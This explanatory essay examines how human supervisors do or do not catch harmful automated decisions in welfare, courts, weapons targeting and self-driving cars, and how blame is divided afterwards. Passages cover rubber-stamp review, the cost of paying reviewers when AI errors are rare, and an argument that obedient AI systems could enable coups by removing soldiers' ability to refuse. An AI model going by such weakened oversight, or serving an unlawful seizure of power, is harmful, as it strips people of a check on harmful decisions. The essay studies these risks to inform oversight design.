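Sometimes the people appointed to oversee a system have no power to change it. In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust school-leavers' grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but it could not alter how the algorithm was used. Even if its members had noticed the harm, judged it wrong and felt responsible for preventing it, they could not have stopped the grades from going out.

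### Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County

The call workers in Allegheny County disagreed with their tool far more often. The tool labelled a case a "mandatory" investigation if it gave any child in the case a score of at least 18 out of 20 for the risk of removal from home. A worker then needed a superior's approval to close the case without an investigation. Even so, workers and their superiors overruled the tool in 34% of these cases.

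De-Arteaga and colleagues compared this with the cases that got the label only because of the technical fault. Workers and their superiors closed 43% of those without an investigation, a modest difference of 9 percentage points. The 43% doesn't exactly measure how often they caught the error, because a lower correct score doesn't prove that an investigation was unnecessary.

Workers were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they ordered an investigation in almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, compared with around 30% of the others. Later events suggest they had good reasons. More than half of the investigations into underrated cases led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigations in that range.

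The workers may never have realised that the scores were faulty. The original records were correct even when the tool misread them, so a worker who ignored the score and decided from the records would have appeared to be correcting it. But the workers did take some account of the tool. After it arrived, the share of cases deserving a mandatory label that were investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Workers apparently combined the score with what they already knew, as the county wanted.

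De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest it also helped that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. This advantage may not last, because workers who join after the tool arrives get less practice reading the records without a score. Bainbridge's warning about lost skills would apply to them.

Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that the workers also reduced racial disparities, and repeated the analysis after the county sent them corrected data. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone.

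| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The workers prevented most of the additional disparity that full automation would have caused. They did not make the county's decisions much more equal than before, since the gap was almost as large without the tool. The 17.9-point figure is based on the assumption that, under full automation, every high-risk child would have been investigated, or 58% of all children. If only children with a mandatory label had been investigated, the gap would have been 11.7 points, still larger than the workers' gap.

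The evidence is less clear on whether the workers' decisions were accurate, which equal investigation rates do not show. In the first analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the workers using it, but with the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was better. They also note that the workers were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool, so a sensible decision may be counted as an error when accuracy is measured against the tool's predictions.

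Software can also correct people, as seems to have happened in a field experiment described in *Better Together?* (2025). Child-protection workers who had access to an algorithm's scores showed smaller racial disparities in their investigations of low-risk children. Low scores may have led the workers to see low-risk Black children as similar to other low-risk children.

### Judges and risk scores

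American judges are freer to disagree with software than almost anyone else in these examples. In many places, they decide whether to release a defendant before trial after seeing a score for the risk that he will be rearrested or miss a court date. Reformers hoped the scores would sharply reduce the number of people in jail. According to studies cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, the scores had a smaller effect than expected or none, largely because judges varied so much in how often they followed them.

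Alex Albright (2019) studied bail decisions in Kentucky and found that the racial gap in detention grew after risk scores were introduced. The gap grew because judges in whiter counties followed the scores more often, and because judges were more likely to override a low or moderate rating when the defendant was Black.

Overrides alone can create a disparity. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 Black and 100 white defendants, all rated low risk. If judges override 20 of the recommendations for Black defendants and 10 of those for white defendants, 80 Black and 90 white defendants are released. The gap comes entirely from the judges' decisions. An organisation that took their 15% override rate as evidence of careful supervision would be praising them for overrides that caused harm.

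Judges may also check for only one kind of mistake. Researchers studied errors that people made when calculating recommended sentences in Maryland. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences. These were human errors, but a supervisor of software could similarly catch most harmful decisions of one kind and miss the opposite kind.

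### The cost of paying people to look for rare failures

Employers who want supervisors to catch mistakes also have to reward careful checking. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this becomes more expensive as a system improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their idea, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. When failures are rare, a careful reviewer and a careless one get nearly the same results, so an employer who pays for results can hardly tell them apart.

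A small model shows how the costs grow. It follows the notation of *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, but simplifies the reviewer's choice to checking carefully or not at all. The AI makes a wrong decision with probability p. A careful reviewer catches a wrong decision with probability q, and checking takes her time and effort worth c. If she doesn't check, she catches nothing. The employer can't see whether she checks, but eventually learns whether the final decision was right. It pays her W if the decision was right and nothing if it was wrong, and can't fine her.

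If she approves everything, she is paid with probability 1 − p. If she checks, she is paid with probability 1 − p(1 − q), which is higher by pq. Checking is worth her while only if this higher chance of being paid makes up for the effort:

W × p × q ≥ c, so W ≥ c ÷ (p × q)

If p is ten times smaller, W has to be ten times larger. The table assumes that checking costs the reviewer €1, that she catches 80% of wrong decisions, and that each wrong decision costs the employer €10,000.

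| Share of AI decisions that are wrong | Average pay needed per decision | Average loss prevented per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €12.25 | €800 |
| 1% | €124.75 | €80 |
| 0.1% | €1,249.75 | €8 |

At an error rate of 1%, a check costs €1 in effort and prevents an average loss of €80, but the employer would have to pay nearly €125 to make sure the reviewer did it. Most of that would reward the reviewer for decisions that were right anyway. An employer concerned only with money would give up on careful checking, although it might keep a reviewer for appearances. Bastani and Cachon add that some employers may delay adopting a better AI, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged.

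The paradox depends on the payment scheme. If the employer instead paid the reviewer a bonus for each wrong decision she caught, the bonus would have to be €1,250 at an error rate of 0.1%. But she would earn it only about once in every 1,250 decisions, so the average cost would stay at €1 per decision. This works only if somebody can confirm that the decisions she stopped were wrong. Otherwise, she could earn bonuses by rejecting harmless ones.

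Predictable failures also make supervision easier. Suppose an AI is wrong 1% of the time, but all its mistakes occur in one recognisable tenth of the cases. The error rate in that tenth is 10%, so the employer could pay €12.25 for each of those decisions and leave the rest unchecked. Bastani and Cachon therefore favour AI that is reliably strong at some tasks and reliably weak at others. An AI whose mistakes could occur anywhere is harder to supervise, even if it makes fewer of them.

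In the model, people check only for money. This is too pessimistic about some professions, since a child-welfare worker presumably has reasons other than money to care whether a child is safe. But Wharton warns in its summary that professional norms alone won't keep people attentive when an AI rarely fails. The Claude Code testers' poor results are consistent with this, though that trial did not vary how much testers earned for catching a dangerous command.

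The argument explains the public-sector cases less well. Between 8% and 14% of women with the lowest VioGén ratings report further harm, so mistakes are not especially rare, and overworked officers would struggle to find them however well they were paid. The model also depends on the employer wanting to catch the mistakes, but the Polish managers who banned overrides and the Australian managers who rewarded volume evidently had other priorities.

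### What the cases of resistance have in common

The Allegheny County workers had several advantages over the Spanish police and the Polish counsellors. They had time to look at the records. They also got information from the call that didn't pass through the tool, so they didn't automatically repeat its mistakes. They were used to making the decision themselves, and their employer expected them to disagree with the score sometimes.

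These advantages came together, so it is hard to say which mattered most, but the cases do rule out some simple explanations. The Allegheny workers went against a third of the mandatory labels even though they needed permission each time, so a small obstacle to disagreeing doesn't necessarily stop people. An outright ban, as in some Polish offices, does stop them. Spanish officers have formal authority and meet the woman in person, yet they accept nearly every rating, so authority and contact with the victim are not enough without time to investigate. The Kentucky judges had more professional standing than any of the other groups, but their overrides widened a racial gap.

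The override rates are not directly comparable, because a VioGén rating sets the level of protection unless an officer changes it, whereas an Allegheny score was only one of several things a worker was supposed to consider. Allegheny County was also unusually open about the fault in its tool, and an agency that lets researchers study its mistakes may be better than most at letting its staff correct them.

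The two groups also differed in how much work an override created. An Allegheny worker who went against a mandatory label left the county with one fewer family to investigate, while a Spanish officer who raises a rating gives her colleagues another woman to protect. Overruling a harmful decision often adds work, as it does in Spain, because an institution often introduces software to ration something it doesn't have enough of for everyone. A supervisor who overrules a decision to turn someone away then has to find the money, bed or patrol car that the software was meant to save.

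## Supervisors of weapons and targeting systems

Supervisors of weapons may have only minutes to decide and can't reverse the harm. They can rarely correct a mistake, whereas a police officer who accepts a risk rating that is too low can still raise it the next day. Refusing can also be more dangerous with weapons, because a supervisor who dismisses a real attack as a false alarm may get people on her own side killed.

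### Petrov and the Patriot crews

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer system that searched satellite data for American missile launches reported an attack. Stanislav Petrov, an officer on duty at the command centre near Moscow, couldn't spend long checking the report because the system was meant to give the Soviet Union a few extra minutes to decide how to react.

Stanislav Petrov knew that the satellites had reported the attack with the highest certainty, and that engineers had built the system to rule out false alarms. But it had detected only five missiles, and he didn't believe anyone would start a war with so few, according to All That's Interesting's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who ‘Saved The World’*. He reported a malfunction. The broadcaster RFE/RL explains that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as a launch, and that a program meant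 to filter out such reflections had failed.

This example uses invented numbers to show how much the missile count could matter. Suppose Petrov at first thought the alarm equally likely to be real or false. If one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few, the alarm was 50 times as likely to be false as real, and the chance of a real attack would fall from 50% to about 2%. Like the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Petrov had relevant knowledge that didn't come from the machine.

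The warning system didn't launch missiles, so nothing would fire just because Petrov hesitated. But others expected him to pass warnings on, and the National Security Archive reports that he was certain nobody would have objected if he had. His superiors praised him at first, but later reprimanded him over his paperwork and reassigned him. He said the false alarm had embarrassed senior officers and scientists.

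Petrov's case is weak evidence about how often officers refuse. He became famous because he turned out to be right, and most of what we know about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later.

In the 2003 Iraq war, American crews did not stop their Patriot air-defence systems from shooting down two friendly aircraft. FlightGlobal reports that a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado on 22 March, killing both crew members, and that a similar incident on 2 April destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

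The army psychologist Hawley writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Patriot missile system needs an operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless the operator vetoes the launch. The operator can also abort a missile in flight. The system had classified the Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The rules allowed the crew to fire at such missiles in self-defence.

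After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired again. They left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered the crews to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He had forgotten, or didn't know, that the crews' systems were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

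The commanders had tried to require human approval for a shot instead of only allowing a veto, but the officer approved one without realising it. An army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what they had been trained to do.

A general told Hawley's organisation that the crews' work was 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Their training also made them unlikely to question the machine during that minute. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, concluded that operators had learned to trust the software and that the system's largely automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports, quoting an army briefing,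 that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

In Iraq, Patriot crews faced only nine enemy ballistic missiles, amid about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Patriot engaged all nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so a crew that trusted it was usually right, but 2 of its 11 engagements (18%) were wrongful. It shot down only about one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. When real targets are this rare, even a tiny error rate per flight can make a large share of engagements wrongful.

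After the second incident, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. The units launched no more missiles in that phase of the war. Hawley points out that it was lucky there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at, because one can arrive before anybody obtains permission. Requiring approval prevents some wrongful shots but could also let a real attack through.

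Petrov's situation differed from that of the Patriot crews in at least two ways that could explain the different outcomes. He had a reason for doubt that didn't come from the machine, and he didn't have to interrupt a weapon that was about to fire. The Patriot crews saw the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. After the order of 2 April, their system could fire without any further human decision. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

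Overruling a machine can also kill people. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes this as a case in which the crew, under extreme stress, rejected correct output from the ship's combat system. A supervisor who distrusts every machine would avoid the Patriot crews' mistake but could easily reject correct output.

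### Reviewing the targets that Lavender marked

The Patriot incidents happened in sudden emergencies, but armies also use software to prepare lists of targets, which in principle leaves more time for review. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. According to Fortune (2024), the army had previously allowed assassinations only after thoroughly assessing a target and finding that he was a senior Hamas operative.

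The investigation cites six unnamed sources in Israeli intelligence, according to The Conversation. The best-known claim comes from one of them, in a passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces. This source said that people often acted as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. A later commentary in +972 Magazine attributes the 20 seconds to "intelligence officers" in the plural, which makes the claim sound better supported than it was in the original passage.

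The army says that the system's data is only advisory and that people still make the key targeting decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). This could be consistent with the unnamed source's account, because someone who approves a target after 20 seconds has still formally made the decision. The army's answer doesn't show how carefully its officers checked the targets.

The Philadelphia Inquirer also relays +972's report that about 10% of Lavender's targets were mistakes, such as a man with the same name as a Hamas member or someone who had inherited a phone number. If both reported figures are right, an officer could review 180 targets in an hour, about 18 of them mistakes. Checking that each target was male would not reveal that the system had confused a man with a militant. The officer would need to see the intelligence behind the recommendation, but the army did not require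 officers to examine it, according to Abraham's investigation.

Kahn and colleagues think the claim that reviewers had only seconds was probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they say that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders would accept. If so, commanders made the most important decision before anybody reviewed an individual target. A reviewer could apply their standard carefully and still approve many wrongful strikes, because the standard allowed for them. Giving reviewers 10 minutes instead of 20 seconds would make little difference unless they could also apply a stricter standard.

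The Conversation also mentions an intelligence officer who told the Guardian that the system "made it easier" to carry out large numbers of strikes. He may have meant that handing part of the decision to a machine made him feel less responsible, or that the system saved work. He was one of the same unnamed sources, so his remark does not independently support the investigation.

### Targeting in 2026

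American commanders' use of AI in the war against Iran has made the speed of review more important. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a Bloomberg report, say that US Central Command extensively used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help identify targets. The system reportedly got information to senior commanders for a decision in minutes rather than hours or days, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period. These figures don't include how many proposed targets commanders rejected, or how many they should have rejected.

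Human control of weapons was also one source of a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US government. The Straits Times describes the debate as focused on a seemingly binary distinction between fully autonomous weapons and weapons under human control. It argues that a system that leaves the final decision to a person can still vastly increase the number of potential targets and shorten the time for each decision to minutes or seconds.

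The history of Patriot gives some support to this objection. Hawley writes that American air-defence systems had operated for roughly 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, officials would say that a system met the requirement even if it had little more than "a warm body" at the control station. Both sides in a dispute could therefore agree that a human must control a weapon and still disagree about almost everything that matters to a supervisor, such as how long she has to decide, what she can see, and whether the weapon fires if she does nothing.

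### Experiments on lethal decisions

Researchers have tested whether people change simulated decisions to kill when a machine disagrees. In the first experiment in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 participants each made 12 decisions about drone strikes. The researchers first reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

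In each trial, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A humanoid robot, either in the room or on a screen, then agreed or disagreed with them at random. It had told them that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was theirs. Finally, they identified the target again and chose whether to fire a missile.

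When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and their decision about the missile went against their original identification in 61.9%. They were right 72.1% of the time before hearing from the robot, but only 53.8% of the time, close to chance, after it disagreed. The robot's physical presence made no detectable difference.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. The participants gave the robot too much weight, since its advice was random, but they had no feedback from which they could have learned this. If someone who is right 72% of the time disagrees with an equally accurate partner, each of them has a 50% chance of being right. Changing her mind about half the time would then not make her less accurate on average. The participants' mistake was to assume that the robot's advice was informative, and a soldier would naturally make the same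 assumption about a system the army had issued her.

Participants who kept their original answer after the robot disagreed had been 66% confident in it on average, compared with 49% for those who changed theirs. Participants were also less likely to reverse an initial judgement that the target was an ally, which suggests that reluctance to kill protected some civilians, although not reliably. In a second experiment, which had 423 participants according to the Houston Herald, people again reversed their decisions in most cases when the robot disagreed.

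People resisted bad advice much better when they could check it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy. Participants had five practice rounds and then ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each identification. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

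Participants changed their answers after 23% of recommendations. Some of those changes were corrections, so the figure does not measure automation bias. People with a little knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answers on an AI's advice. After controlling for other characteristics, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that the rate of such changes rose from 20% among people with the least background in AI to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% among those with the most. They suggest that beginners know enough to trust AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

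Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original study. The comparison included only cases where the AI contradicted the participant in the easier rounds, in which everyone had enough visible evidence to find the right answer.

| Result when the AI contradicted the participant | General public | West Point cadets |
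|---|---|---|
| Adopted a wrong answer from the AI | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected a right answer from the AI | 45.1% | 44.4% |

These percentages include cases in which the AI was right and so could not mislead anyone. A statistical model estimates that when the AI was wrong, about 18% of participants from the public and 8% of cadets followed its advice. In this task, both groups were much more likely to keep a wrong answer than to give up a correct one because of the AI.

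Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain the cadets' better results. The academy's selection of students could also contribute, as could the timing of the test, which the cadets took in 2025, three years after the public did. The cadets were also more accurate in the practice rounds (77% compared with 52%), but the difference in how often the two groups followed wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

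Differences in the evidence available to participants probably explain much of the contrast with Holbrook's results. Participants who saw an aircraft could compare its wings and tail with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol that had already disappeared. An officer who sees a name and a recommendation, without the intelligence behind it, is in a position more like that of Holbrook's participants. She may have no way to recognise a wrongful strike, even if she is willing to refuse one.

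Advice can also change which deaths people find acceptable. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Saving all the soldiers and none of the civilians would result in 4 million deaths, while saving all the civilians and none of the soldiers would result in 6 million.

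After their assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answers. Robot and human assistants were about equally persuasive. When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 returned to their original answers. Since every cadet received advice, some might have changed their minds only because the researchers asked again. Still, if an officer's view of an acceptable strike can change this easily, a system that recommends strikes might weaken her objections without misleading her about any facts.

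### Soldiers' refusal as a check on power

A machine that works perfectly could be more dangerous than one that makes mistakes if its commander gives it an unlawful order. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that people who try to seize power have always needed others to cooperate. A president who wants to arrest the opposition needs soldiers to make the arrests, and they can refuse. If AI systems that obey the president replace those soldiers, he can have the arrests made without persuading anyone.

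One objection is that soldiers often obey unlawful orders. At My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers, though a few men refused to take part. Most of Milgram's participants obeyed an experimenter who had no power to punish them, whereas an army can punish soldiers severely. Soldiers may also disobey a lawful government, since military coups depend on troops who follow the plotters instead. Replacing those troops with machines that obeyed only lawful orders would make such coups harder.

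These objections show that soldiers' ability to disobey is an unreliable check, but it can still deter a president from giving an order. A president who thinks that one regiment in ten might refuse has to worry about whether the others will join it, and may never give the order. There would then be no refusal to record, so counting how often soldiers have disobeyed underestimates how much their ability to disobey has mattered.

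The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could be built to refuse unlawful attacks. He proposed an "ethical governor", a part of a weapon's software that would check each lethal action against the laws of war and block any that broke them. A robot needn't act out of fear or revenge, or kill to protect itself, so in principle it could refuse more consistently than a frightened young soldier.

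Such a machine would still depend on correct information. A governor that allowed Patriot to fire on ballistic missiles would have approved the shot on 2 April 2003, because the system had classified what it detected as a ballistic missile. The machine would also depend on whoever controls its software. Someone planning a coup would have a strong reason to remove the constraint or change what it treats as lawful, and the change could affect every robot at once. Getting the same result from human soldiers would require winning over or intimidating a great many people, who might talk to each other.

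Arkin's proposal therefore addresses the worry about battlefield atrocities better than the worry about coups. The people who control the software may sincerely want the machine to refuse to commit atrocities, but in a coup they may be the ones giving the orders it should refuse.

### One supervisor over many machines

An army could try to keep the human check by putting a person in charge of a group of machines. How much this helps depends partly on how many people remain. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in an American army corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff.

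If 1% of the people involved in targeting would refuse an unlawful order and raise the alarm, and each decides independently, a group of 2,000 would almost certainly include at least one such person. A group of 20 would have only about an 18% chance of including one. The real difference could be smaller, because many of the 2,000 wouldn't know enough about a target to object. It could also be larger, because one person's refusal can encourage others and a commander can find 20 loyal people much more easily than 2,000.

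A lone supervisor also has less time for each decision. For example, a supervisor of ten drones that each propose a strike every ten minutes would receive 60 proposals an hour. If she needed five minutes to review each one properly, she could review only 12. If she had only a veto, the other 48 strikes would go ahead without a proper review. If the drones needed her approval, her commanders would probably press her to hurry.

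A person supervising ten drones has one advantage over a soldier in the field. If all ten run the same software, she may notice that they are all making the same mistake, and with a button that grounds them, she could stop far more harm than a rifleman who lowers his weapon. This could make her a good safeguard against malfunctions if she has enough time to notice a pattern. She is a much weaker safeguard against her own commander, who can choose someone loyal for her job or replace her after she presses the button.

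## Who is held responsible when a supervisor lets harm through

Felt responsibility is how much a supervisor sees a harmful outcome as her own doing. Blame is how much other people hold it against her. Legal liability is the payment or penalty a court or regulator can impose on someone for it. A supervisor who lets a harmful decision through might feel little responsibility, lose her job anyway, and then see a court order the manufacturer to pay the victim.

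A supervisor's sense of responsibility matters while she is deciding whether it is her job to stop a harmful decision. Blame and liability come afterwards, so they can influence her only if she expects them. If she expects more trouble for stopping a harmless decision than for letting a harmful one through, holding her accountable could make her refuse less often.

### Felt responsibility when only one option is left

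In the experiment in *Don't blame me*, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each watched ten 40-second flights. An alarm announced a problem such as bad weather, and ten seconds later the video stopped and the screen showed six possible actions. Participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Software greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the participant's group. For nine flights, the software left the right action available. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced at least one crash.

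Participants with one selectable action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had known less and had less influence on the outcome. Having six options rather than two made no significant difference, so one real alternative may be enough to keep people feeling responsible. Participants with one option could reject it, but doing so did nothing to save the drone. A benefits supervisor is in a similar position if rejecting a decision sends the case back to the same software, which makes the same decision again.

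Participants rarely rejected every option. The results list 22 such decisions in the one-option group, 11 with two options, 6 with four and 11 with six, for a total of 50 out of 2,800. The paper's discussion gives the total as 44 and doesn't explain the discrepancy. Both figures are below 2%, but they don't show that people are unwilling to refuse, because on the first nine flights a participant who rejected the only available action was rejecting the right one.

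The software made decisions significantly more accurate only when it left a single option. People choosing between two actions did no better than people choosing between six. In this experiment, the restriction that made the drone safer was also the one that made its supervisors feel less responsible, so a designer may not be able to have both a safer drone and supervisors who feel fully responsible for it.

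Participants with one option did not compensate by holding the developer more responsible, since ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups. According to the abstract, ratings of the AI's responsibility did not differ significantly either, but the results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six options.

Everyone gave these ratings after a crash that nobody could have prevented. The people with several options felt responsible for it because they thought they had made a choice that mattered. How responsible people feel evidently depends on how much control they believe they had, which can differ from how much they actually had. The intermediaries who relayed orders to give electric shocks could have refused, but they also felt less responsible than people who chose for themselves.

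*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) concludes that when a system is much better than its user at a task, the user may correctly feel that she contributes little. But outsiders such as managers may overestimate her contribution and hold her responsible for a bad outcome, even when she was right to trust the system.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who work with automated systems can protect the technology by taking the blame for a system over which they had little control. She calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

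One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and its other readings suggested there was too much water, so the operators shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. Over a third of the core melted as a result. Within two weeks, a newspaper headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. It later emerged that the pipe whose blockage started the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and that managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. A presidential commission also described systemic problems, but wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

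Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. The stall warning made matters worse because it stopped when the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings, and started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on this model, but not yet on this plane. French investigators listed problems with the system's feedback and the crew's training as well as the crew's mistakes, while American headlines focused on the pilots.

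Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators approve autopilots. An autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If an accident happens because people are bad at taking over suddenly, the software has still met its standard, so only the pilot can officially have failed. A company could put a supervisor in the same position by certifying its software on the assumption that she will catch its mistakes.

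Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Because of a software error, the machine indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians gave another. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already assigned fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also could not detect the malfunction unless patients reported pain. She therefore expects crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has examined the software.

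Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they can't show how common it is. She also studied public perceptions, mostly in the United States, rather than court decisions. The operators at Three Mile Island did make the accident worse, by overriding an automatic system that was working. Whether a supervisor is a moral crumple zone depends on how much control they had, which people will often dispute. One way to settle the dispute is to ask whether a competent, attentive person in the same position would have stopped the harm. If the supervisor had time to look, enough information to recognise the problem and a working stop button, it is fair to give them a large share of the blame.

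### How people divide blame between a human and a machine

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. In most of them, one driver controlled the car and a second monitored it and could intervene, and either driver could be a human or a machine. In some crashes, the main driver kept the car on course to hit the pedestrian and the second driver failed to swerve, so both made a mistake. In others, only the second driver made a mistake, by steering the car off a safe course and into the pedestrian.

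When a human and a machine both made a mistake, participants blamed the human more. The gap was about 17 points on a 100-point scale in the first two studies, and about 11 in a study that presented the crash as a newspaper article. It was less than 3 points when a representative sample of 2,000 Americans read newspaper articles. That gap was still statistically significant, and most demographic groups tended to blame the human more, but a difference that small might not matter much in practice.

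In one study, people blamed an automated car less for the same mistake when a human was supposed to be monitoring it. A fully automated car that failed to swerve received 75.6 points of blame, but the car received only 59.5 when a human monitor also failed. This is close to what Elish describes, although participants still blamed the machine a good deal.

People may blame supervisors more for a harmful override than for failing to intervene. Awad and colleagues' regression estimates from their first study imply a rating of about 85 for a human supervisor who steers into the pedestrian and 76 for one who fails to swerve. In the second study, the figures are about 82 and 68. The researchers did not test this difference, and a supervisor who wrongly intervenes is the only one who made a mistake, so it is natural for her to attract more blame. Still, the difference gives a person who only wants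 to avoid blame a reason to leave the machine alone.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked participants to act as potential jurors and judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient after an AI gave advice. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who followed the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care did not get the same protection.

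Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Jurors were more likely to side against the radiologist if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. This is partly reasonable because a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning has ignored evidence that she wouldn't have had if the AI had missed the abnormality. However, if the AI also flags many healthy scans, dismissing warnings is part of her job, and a juror who sees only the one case she missed may not realize that.

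All these participants knew they were judging invented cases. Real jurors hear experts, receive legal instructions and argue with each other, any of which might change how they divide the blame.

### The Uber driver and the Tesla verdict

In March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, with her bicycle. Uber operated the car and employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel, monitor it and take over in an emergency. Police said Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone. The car's software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Elish cites a report that the Volvo would have been expected to stop in time if that braking had been active.

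Within days, the local police chief said Uber appeared unlikely to be at fault and that he wouldn't rule out charges against the driver. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. In its final report, the US National Transportation Safety Board gave her distraction as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers. The company settled with Herzberg's family without a trial.

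Vasquez fits the idea of a moral crumple zone only in part. She could see the road and had working brakes, so she had more control than the technicians who used the Therac-25. But Uber had designed a job that required hours of attention to a car that usually needed no help, and Mackworth's experiments had shown in the 1940s that people's attention declines during such work. Vasquez was at fault for looking away and Uber for making a person's constant attention the main protection against its software's errors, but only Vasquez received a criminal sentence.

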